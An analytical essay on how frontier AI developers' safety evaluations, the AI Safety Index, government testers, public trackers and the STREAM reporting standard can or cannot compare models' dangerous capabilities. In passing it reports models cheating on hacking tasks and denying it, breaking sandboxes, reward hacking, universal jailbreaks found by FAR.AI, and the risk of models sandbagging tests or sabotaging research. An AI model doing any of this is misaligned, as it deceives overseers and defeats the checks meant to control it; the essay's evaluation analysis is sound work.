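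- Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether Claude Opus 4.7 had reached CB-1, and required strong safeguards anyway. It concluded that the model had not reached CB-2, partly because experts found it weak at work that needed new approaches.
- Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below its "alert threshold", an early warning that comes before the critical level.
- xAI assigned Grok 4.1 no level at all.

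GPT-5.5 may be more dangerous than Gemini 3.1 Pro, as this list suggests. But the list would look the same if the two models were equally capable and OpenAI had been more cautious than Google.

"Not reached" can also mean different things within one company. Gemini 3.1 Pro had "not reached" the critical level in either hacking or biology, but it was closer to danger in hacking, where it had passed the alert threshold. Google can also raise an alert threshold after a model passes it, if the company judges that the model is still far from the critical level and the risks are acceptable. The same words could then describe different levels of capability in two reports a year apart.

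Google and Anthropic differ on whether expected acceleration counts toward their thresholds for AI research. Google's acceleration level applies once a model "has been used to accelerate AI development" well beyond historical rates, while Anthropic's threshold applies when the company observes or expects a specified acceleration. As thezvi recounts, Anthropic concluded in its card for Mythos 5.2 that using the model internally did not double the company's rate of progress. The central estimate was 1.88 times, but the 95% interval ran from 1.62 to 2.28. A day after the release, Anthropic acknowledged that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected of future models. Under Google's wording, a company in the same position could have reported that it had not met the threshold.

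### What developers conclude about manipulation

Manipulation is even harder to compare because the developers assess different activities. The Index covers the conclusions for Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the entries for GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.20 come from those models' own cards.

| Developer and model | Published conclusion | What the developer tested |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | It would need substantial human direction for most steps of an influence campaign | Running a campaign |
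| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | None | No separate test reported |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | It is below the alert threshold | Changing people's minds in conversation |
| xAI, Grok 4.20 | Its poor result in a simple game makes a serious persuasion risk unlikely | Winning a word game against another model |

The three conclusions are all reassuring, but they could all be true whichever model is the most manipulative. Gemini 3.1 Pro's highest odds ratio was 3.6, the same as Gemini 3 Pro's. If 30 of every 100 people in the comparison group changed their minds, that ratio would mean about 61 of every 100 people who talked to the model did too. Anthropic found that Opus 4.7 can't run a campaign alone, but that doesn't show whether it would change more or fewer minds in such a conversation. Without a result from OpenAI, its models can't be ranked either.

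The Index's own table has the same problem. Its manipulation entry for Grok 4.1 refers to tests of lying and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Grok 4.1 did worse than its predecessor on both, but neither test measures whether it can change anyone's mind.

The persuasiveness rankings described earlier are real comparisons, because outside researchers gave every model the same task. They apply only to the versions and settings the researchers used.

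### Which comparisons are valid

Even without a benchmark shared across companies, the public can compare a developer's new model with its old one if both took the same test, because a difference in test difficulty can't explain the gap in scores. For example, Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 on finding the same 1,829 published software vulnerabilities. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards disabled, found 81.3%. Chance could move either figure by only a point or two, so Mythos 5.2 is clearly better at this task. It missed 44% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 5.5 (10.4% compared with 18.7%).

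The sharp fall in sandbox-breaking between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 is likewise a valid finding, even though its cause is uncertain. Opus 5.5 used outside files or credentials in 3.3% of the scenarios and Sonnet 5.5 in 5.1%, so the low rate isn't unique to Mythos 5.2.

| Comparison | Is it valid? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One developer's models on an unchanged test | Yes, for what the test measures | Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 finding known flaws |
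| One developer's models after a change in prompts or monitor | Only if the developer reruns the older model | Stealth rates of Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 |
| Several developers' models against a human baseline on a shared benchmark | Yes, if the gap is large | Virology scores more than twice the experts' average |
| Two developers' models a few points apart on a shared benchmark | No, unless the set-ups match and the sample is large enough | Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra in virology |
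| Scores from two different in-house tests | No | Gemini's odds ratio and Grok's win rate |
| Decisions about two developers' thresholds | No | GPT-5.5 at "High" and Gemini 3.1 Pro below "critical" |
| Whether each developer reported testing a category | Yes, as a comparison of developers | Persuasion at Google DeepMind and OpenAI |
| Models that outsiders tested in the same way | Yes, for those versions and settings | Experiments on political persuasion |

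Readers can usually check whether a developer tested a category. From that, they can learn what the company considered worth measuring, or at least worth publishing, but not how its model would have scored or how thorough the testing was. Anthropic's chemistry evidence for Opus 4.7 came from two experts, compared with nine in biology, yet both categories would count as "tested".

Developers' tests can change quickly. According to the previous edition of the Future of Life Institute's Index, Anthropic did no chemical testing on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Google DeepMind tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on the chemistry part of WMDP, the public question set that xAI used for Grok 4. Chemistry was therefore closer to having a shared benchmark in 2025 than the same companies' newer cards suggest. The current edition's summary of Gemini 3.1 Pro's tests doesn't list WMDP.

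### What the AI Safety Index grades

The Index gives the public a ranking of companies on safety, which system cards don't. The latest edition, Summer 2026, was published in July and covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains, using evidence available by June 3. The institute collected public documents and sent each company a survey, which five of them answered. Seven outside experts then graded the domains they knew about, from A to F, and the institute averaged their grades.

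| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D- |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D |
| Overall | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) | F (0.65) |

One sentence in the Index gives OpenAI a C+ overall, but its grade table gives a C, as does Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). OpenAI's score was 0.02 below the 2.3 that a C+ is worth on the American scale. Such a small gap means little, because the reviewers chose their own weights for the indicators and not every reviewer graded every domain. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't calculate how much the reviewers disagreed.

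The Index mostly grades what companies do about safety and how much they disclose. One indicator covers whether a company systematically tests for dangerous capabilities, and another covers how clearly it explains its elicitation methods. A company can earn credit for both while reporting that its model has dangerous capabilities. Anthropic ranks first, although the Index describes its Mythos model as having an unprecedented ability to find and exploit unknown software flaws. Mistral ranks last, and the institute found no dangerous-capability tests for its model. Mistral's low grade is a good reason to distrust its assurances, but its model could still be much less dangerous than Anthropic's.

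The "current harms" domain comes closest to grading danger. It includes reported incidents, military uses and four outside benchmarks of behaviour, including how models handle harmful requests and whether they stay honest under pressure. These benchmarks use the same tasks for different companies' models, but the domain makes up only a sixth of the overall grade. If a reviewer weighted its nine indicators equally, the four benchmarks would contribute about 7% of the total. None of them measures how much a model could help with a weapon or how well it could run a covert campaign.

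The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't tell whether a company does little or only publishes little, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the first edition for which it didn't return the survey. The missing answers may have contributed, but the reviewers also cited, among other problems, "gaping holes" in its risk assessment and reports that people used Grok to create sexual images of minors.

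*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares the card with earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It assesses how transparent and verifiable the cards are, and explicitly does not evaluate the models.

Such grades are still useful to someone worried about danger. A company that looks for problems is more likely to find them, and publishing its methods gives outsiders a better chance of noticing mistakes. The grades help readers decide how far to trust a company's claims about its model, but they don't measure how dangerous the model is.

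### The bias towards biology and hacking

Anyone who uses published scores to rank models by danger has to rely mostly on biology and hacking tests. If two models had equal scores in both but one was far better at manipulation, the ranking would place them level and understate the danger of the better manipulator. The ranking would always err in this direction, because ability in a category without a shared benchmark can't raise a model's danger ranking.

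Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.20 had similar virology scores, but Claude models ranked first and Grok models last in one of the outside persuasion studies. The two results come from different Claude versions, so the comparison is imprecise, but it suggests that virology scores are a poor guide to persuasiveness.

A ranking that covers only the two shared categories may still capture much of what matters, because a pandemic or a major cyberattack could do enormous harm. Leaving out chemical weapons is fairly reasonable, since they would probably kill fewer people than a pandemic. It is harder to justify leaving out sabotage, because a model that secretly undermined its developer's safety work could make every other risk worse.

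Training can increase the bias. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic experimented with selectively reducing Opus 4.7's hacking abilities during training. A model that is worse at hacking poses less risk from hacking, so it should rank as safer in that category. But if a developer reduced only the abilities that shared benchmarks measure, its model would also rank as safer in any overall ranking based on those benchmarks, even if it had become better at manipulation or sabotage.

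## Can outside testing and reporting standards fill the gap?

The bias towards biology and hacking would shrink if readers could get comparable results for the other categories elsewhere. An outside body could run the same tests on every company's models, or public trackers could publish rankings that don't depend on system cards. Developers could also keep their own tests but describe them in a common format, so readers at least know what each score means.

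### One tester for several developers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has shown that one body can compare rival companies' models. In July 2026, it tested five frontier models for cheating on hacking tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). AISI has also compared open and closed models by name, and found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

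AISI has published fewer comparisons of developers in the five categories that lack a shared benchmark. It supported the large persuasion experiments described earlier, but those were research studies, not routine checks on each new model. Its replication results combine different companies' models into one trend. Some of its sabotage work appears only in the developers' own cards. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, for example, includes sections on AISI's tests of the model's alignment and of how well it can be monitored. If Anthropic and OpenAI both published their results on the same AISI sabotage test, that test would become a shared benchmark without the companies having to agree on one.

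Testing conditions would also have to match, because changing the monitor can change the result, as it can with stealth rates. OpenAI temporarily asked AISI to use only OpenAI's own models to process full records of reasoning, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). AISI said this made its evaluations less effective and less comparable.

AISI also depends on companies, and on the US government, for access. Mythos 5.1 was the first Anthropic model that AISI did not get to test before release (IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*), although it had tested GPT-6 Astra only days before. Later in September, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back their next models from AISI until US officials had tested them (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI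 models*). The disruption seems to have been temporary. In October, a British minister said AISI was testing the latest models, including Gemini 4 Argon (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*), and in November AISI was among the outside testers of Mythos 5.2. But its access is still voluntary, so a comparison of all the frontier models could lose one at any time.

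The US government's testing centre, CAISSI, has broader access but publishes less. In May 2026, when it was called CAISI, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, so it can test models from all five major US developers. By May, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often give it versions with reduced or no safeguards, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. It focuses on hacking, biological weapons and chemical weapons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

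CAISSI is therefore probably best placed to compare companies' models on chemical weapons, and perhaps nuclear weapons. But it has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), and in August members of Congress began asking why. It has no permanent leader, and its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could lead to findings being softened or suppressed.

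The White House keeps its voluntary testing framework confidential, and a presidential order from June sets up a classified benchmark for hacking only. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside could catch a mistake. The article recommends adding federally funded research centres as assessors, because they don't rely on money from the developers whose models they would judge.

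In the autumn, the leaders of the largest US companies signed a one-page voluntary accord that includes audits by an external firm, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Such audits could make each company's claims more believable, but they would produce comparable scores only if all the auditors used the same tests.

METR publishes more, including a time horizon measure that compares models from many companies. But this measure is only indirect evidence of whether a model could replicate itself, and it doesn't cover persuasion or knowledge of weapons.

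Even a good outside test compares models unevenly if some get more attention than others. The table shows how much access varied in late 2026.

| Tester and model | Access |
|---|---|
| AISI, Claude Mythos 5.1 | None before release |
| AISI, GPT-6 Astra | Tested before release; duration not given |
| METR, Claude Opus 5.5 | Ten business days, five tasks |
| SecureBio, GPT-6.2 Astra | Three working weeks, several safeguard settings |
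| US government, models that reach its classified hacking threshold | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get them |

More time allows better elicitation, so a higher score may reflect a longer test. Results also depend on the exact version tested. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant, with OpenAI's separate biological classifiers switched off, that rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new variant that refused every such request. A tester whose access ended before the new variant arrived would have reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the same product. The fix was good for safety, but changes like this make it harder to compare companies.

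Tests before release may also come too late to prevent sabotage. According to Inc. Russia, AISI's leaders warned in a letter published on November 30 that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them. A model could undermine its developer's research during those months. AISI plans to propose voluntary standards for monitoring models and for openness about automated research, which might help even if they don't produce a score that can be compared across developers.

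### What public trackers measure

An organization that runs a public tracker can test any model it can buy access to, without the developer's invitation. Gray Swan (2026), a security company founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker on December 1. The tracker has 17 benchmarks, 12 of which Gray Swan developed with the chipmaker NVIDIA. Those 12 cover risks to businesses, such as data protection, content safety and bias. The others include tests of reward hacking (getting a good score without doing the task), chemical and biological risks, and indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads.

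The differences between models can be very large. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of the reward-hacking tests, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Gray Swan used 25 scenarios, so it must have run them many times to get a rate as low as 0.8% (one failure in 125 runs, for example). Repetition makes the rate more precise for those 25 scenarios but reveals little about how a model behaves in others. The gap between Astra and Fable might disappear with different scenarios, but the gap between Astra and Grok is too wide for the choice of scenarios to matter much.

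Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI companies. It says it pays for the public ones itself, keeps full editorial control and has a published policy on conflicts of interest. NVIDIA's position is odder, because it helped to build 12 of the benchmarks, more than half of the total, and also makes models that the tracker ranks. It did not work on the prompt injection benchmark, where one of its models came last, with attackers succeeding 94.3% of the time. That result shows no sign of favouritism on that test, but it is not evidence about the 12 that NVIDIA helped to build.

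The tracker covers the five categories only marginally. Its test for cheating on tasks is related to sabotage, but a model that takes a shortcut isn't necessarily working against anyone. The tracker also tests for "dark patterns", or manipulative tactics, but in Google DeepMind's persuasion trials, the number of such tactics did not reliably predict how many people changed their minds. Gray Swan describes its chemical and biological test as a measure of capability, while iAfrica reports a finding from it about safeguards, which weakened under sustained pressure.

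A capability test measures how much a model could help with a weapon, while a safeguard test measures how often it helps someone who asks. Suppose model A could give useful help with 80% of dangerous requests but answers only 5% of them, while model B could help with 40% and answers 60%. If ability and refusal are unrelated, A gives useful help in 4% of cases and B in 24%. A would therefore rank as more dangerous on capability, but B would on safeguards. The safeguard ranking is the better guide to the risk from a chatbot as sold, but the capability ranking is more relevant if someone steals the weights and removes the protections.

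Scale AI's *Fortress* is a benchmark that measures safeguards. Experts wrote prompts that try to extract harmful help with terrorism, crime, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Each prompt has its own list of four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether the model's answer contains something usable, and three AI judges from different companies vote on each question. The answer's risk score is the percentage of questions that get a majority of yes votes, so two out of five gives 40%. The model's overall score is the average over all the prompts. Each harmful prompt also has a similar harmless one, so that a model can't look good merely by refusing everything.

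Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a risk score of 13% but refused 21% of the harmless prompts, while DeepSeek R1 had a risk score of 74% and refused only 0.5% of them. A low risk score can mean either that a model withholds dangerous knowledge or that it lacks the knowledge to give a usable answer. Safety that depends on a lack of knowledge may not carry over to the next version. The headline score also averages results on topics ranging from nerve agents to fraud, so it doesn't measure nuclear or chemical risk separately.

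*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) describes a second safeguard ranking, which covers newer models and tests them more aggressively. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, launched it in July. It tried 1,500 combinations of known tricks on each of four models, looking for universal jailbreaks. These are attacks that work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemical weapons. FAR.AI found 448 for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. On the other two models, FAR.AI spent more than $14,200 without finding any.

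FAR.AI's test is probably the clearest public comparison of companies that touches on nuclear and radiological weapons, and it used the same attacks on all four models. But FAR.AI built those attacks from public techniques, so a new technique might still work on Claude or GPT. The test also can't show whether the output of a model whose safeguards have been bypassed would help someone build a weapon.

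Trackers do better when they report capability and safety separately. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, which summarises another tracker, treats models' scores on the chemistry part of WMDP as a measure of capability and their refusals as a measure of safety. On one biology test, only 15% of models refused more than 80% of harmful requests. DualChem also covers both capability and safety for chemistry. For persuasion, replication and sabotage, trackers have no capability ranking that is both direct and current.

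### What a complete report would contain

A reporting standard, the remaining option, would require the least of developers, since they could keep their own tests. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed one for chemical and biological benchmarks in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, nonprofits and AI companies. It has 28 items in six groups. Some items are alternatives, such as those for human and AI graders, so no more than 23 usually apply to a single test.

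| Group | What the developer should report |
|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | Which capability and threat the test concerns; which results would rule the capability in or out; a sample question with an answer |
| Construction and grading | Number of questions; answer format and scoring; how the developer set and checked the grading criteria. For human graders: who they were, how they worked and how often they agreed. For AI graders: which model, how it graded, and whether anyone compared it with people or other AI graders |
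| Elicitation | Exact model version; which safeguards were on, and any adjustment for them; prompts, tools and other techniques |
| Model's performance | Average or best score; uncertainty and number of runs; results under other conditions |
| Baseline | For people: who they were and how the developer recruited them; their scores, and how their test differed from the model's; how the developer got their best effort. Otherwise: why no human baseline was suitable, and what the developer compared the model with instead |
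| Interpretation | Conclusion about risk, and the evidence for it; what would have proved the conclusion wrong, and whether the developer fixed this in advance; expected performance of near-future models; time for studying the results before release; notable disagreements |

Several problems described earlier correspond to lines in this table. The virology scores of Claude and GPT models were hard to compare because elicitation and the treatment of refusals differed. thezvi asked, about Mythos 5.2, what number would have changed Anthropic's mind. That question is the second item under interpretation.

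STREAM also offers a sensible way to handle secrecy. A developer can leave out a dangerous detail, show it to an independent body such as a government institute, and print that body's statement in the card. Tests for nuclear risks could use the same arrangement, but the current version of STREAM covers only fixed benchmarks in chemistry and biology, not red-teaming or trials with people. McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend to areas such as hacking. They also stress that STREAM grades the reporting and not the test, so a developer could get full marks for perfectly describing a bad test.

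*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) applied the standard to three cards from that spring, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the standard's 23 items, eight were fully met by at least one card, and another eight were met only partly. No card met the remaining seven, which included a sample question, full details of elicitation and a statement of what would have disproved the conclusion. The best-documented test in the Gemini card at least partly met 5 of 19 applicable items, compared with 11 of 23 for Opus 4 and 11 of 20 for o3. These were among the most detailed cards of their time, and all three predate the standard, so the results are a baseline rather than an assessment of the companies' current reporting.

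Some of the omissions changed what a reader would conclude. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which made it look like a modest improvement. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model outscored the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest.

### Why a full description doesn't create a common scale

The o3 card also illustrates the limits of reporting. OpenAI ran an early version of the Virology Capabilities Test, in which the model picks one right answer. SecureBio later recommended a harder version, in which the model must find every right answer, and tested the same two models on it.

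| Model | One right answer (OpenAI) | Every right answer (SecureBio) |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 59% | 35% |
| o3 | 59% | 44% |

OpenAI stated which format it used, so a careful reader could tell that 59% on the easier version shouldn't be compared with another company's score on the harder one. But the reader couldn't convert the score without someone running the harder version, because two models that both scored 59% on the easier version scored 35% and 44% on the harder one. The two versions also had slightly different questions, which may explain a little of the change.

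Even if developers published every detail of their sabotage or persuasion tests, putting the results on a common scale would still require shared tasks or models that have been run on both tests. Full reporting makes it easier to link the tests, because an outsider who knows the set-up can rerun a test if the developer also shares the tasks.

Developers report far less than that. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported a result, outsiders supplied these settings 16.6% of the time and developers never did. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation the researchers looked for.

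In the study, 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had a score from only one party, so readers usually can't check it against another. Of the groups of results that came from several organisations, 51.9% contained scores that differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. Most of these benchmarks measure ordinary abilities, and some settings missing from the databases may appear in the original reports. Still, if organisations so often disagree about a model's score on a test with the same name, scores from tests that only one developer runs deserve more suspicion than they get.

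The table sets out how far each substitute reaches into the five categories.

| Category | Outside testers | Public trackers | STREAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Research experiments with AISI's support | Manipulative tactics only | No |
| Autonomous replication | AISI's pooled trend; METR's time horizon as an indirect sign | TakeoverBench's outdated RepliBench scores | No |
| Chemical weapons | CAISSI, without published results | Capability and safeguards | Yes |
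| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Possible in classified settings; no published comparison | Safeguards only | No |
| Sabotage | AISI, for some models | Cheating on tasks, a related behaviour | No |

### The case against shared benchmarks

Filling the empty parts of this table with shared benchmarks would give each company that reports results a reason to train for the tests. Developers want high scores on ordinary benchmarks but may prefer low ones on tests of dangerous capabilities. A model could learn to fail questions that look like the test while keeping the underlying skill. The incentive is strongest where a developer's safety policy depends on a benchmark score. METR notes that xAI and Magic rely on quantitative benchmarks much more than most developers do.

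The usual response is to keep some test questions private. Scale AI, for instance, uses both public and private prompts for FORTRESS. If a model scored 30% on a chemistry test's public questions and 60% on private ones of equal difficulty, its developer would need to explain the difference. Private questions work well against memorised answers but less well in tests for sabotage, because a model can recognise a staged situation it has never seen before.

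Test questions also leak, and a leaked weapons question could be both dangerous and useless for testing. Controlled access, which SecureBio and Irregular already use, reduces both risks but prevents outsiders from checking the questions for mistakes. STREAM's sample question and independent statement would partly make up for this, though I don't expect either to reveal a subtle flaw in the grading.

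Saturation is harder to deal with. The AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, and called it its hardest test of this kind. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours. "It was solved the first time we used it," AISI said, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. AISI had switched off the safeguards against hacking, and the network had no human defenders, but the test was still meant to remain unsolved for longer. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers only OpenAI's models, so the test was saturated before AISI had used it to compare models from different companies.

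Test builders can replace a saturated test, as SecureBio does with its question sets. Scores on the new version can't be compared with earlier ones unless someone runs a few models on both. Replacing a test also costs money, and CAISSI, for one, has little. A saturated test can still show that every model has scored above a human baseline.

The most serious objection is that a single number can look precise while measuring the wrong thing. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that the public biology benchmarks had all saturated quickly, but that it was hard to be certain what this implied about bioweapons, because the tests leave out many of the complications of real laboratory work. Hidden questions, controlled access and regular replacement don't solve this problem. A persuasion benchmark built on ten-minute chats could use all three and be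 impossible to game, yet still be a poor measure of a model's influence on elections.

That is a good argument for running several kinds of test and publishing their results separately instead of averaging them. It is a weaker argument for relying on in-house tests, which can be just as badly matched to the threat. Epoch AI found that developers described most of their other biological evaluations so vaguely that outsiders couldn't judge their quality. Critics can at least discover and report when a shared benchmark measures the wrong thing.
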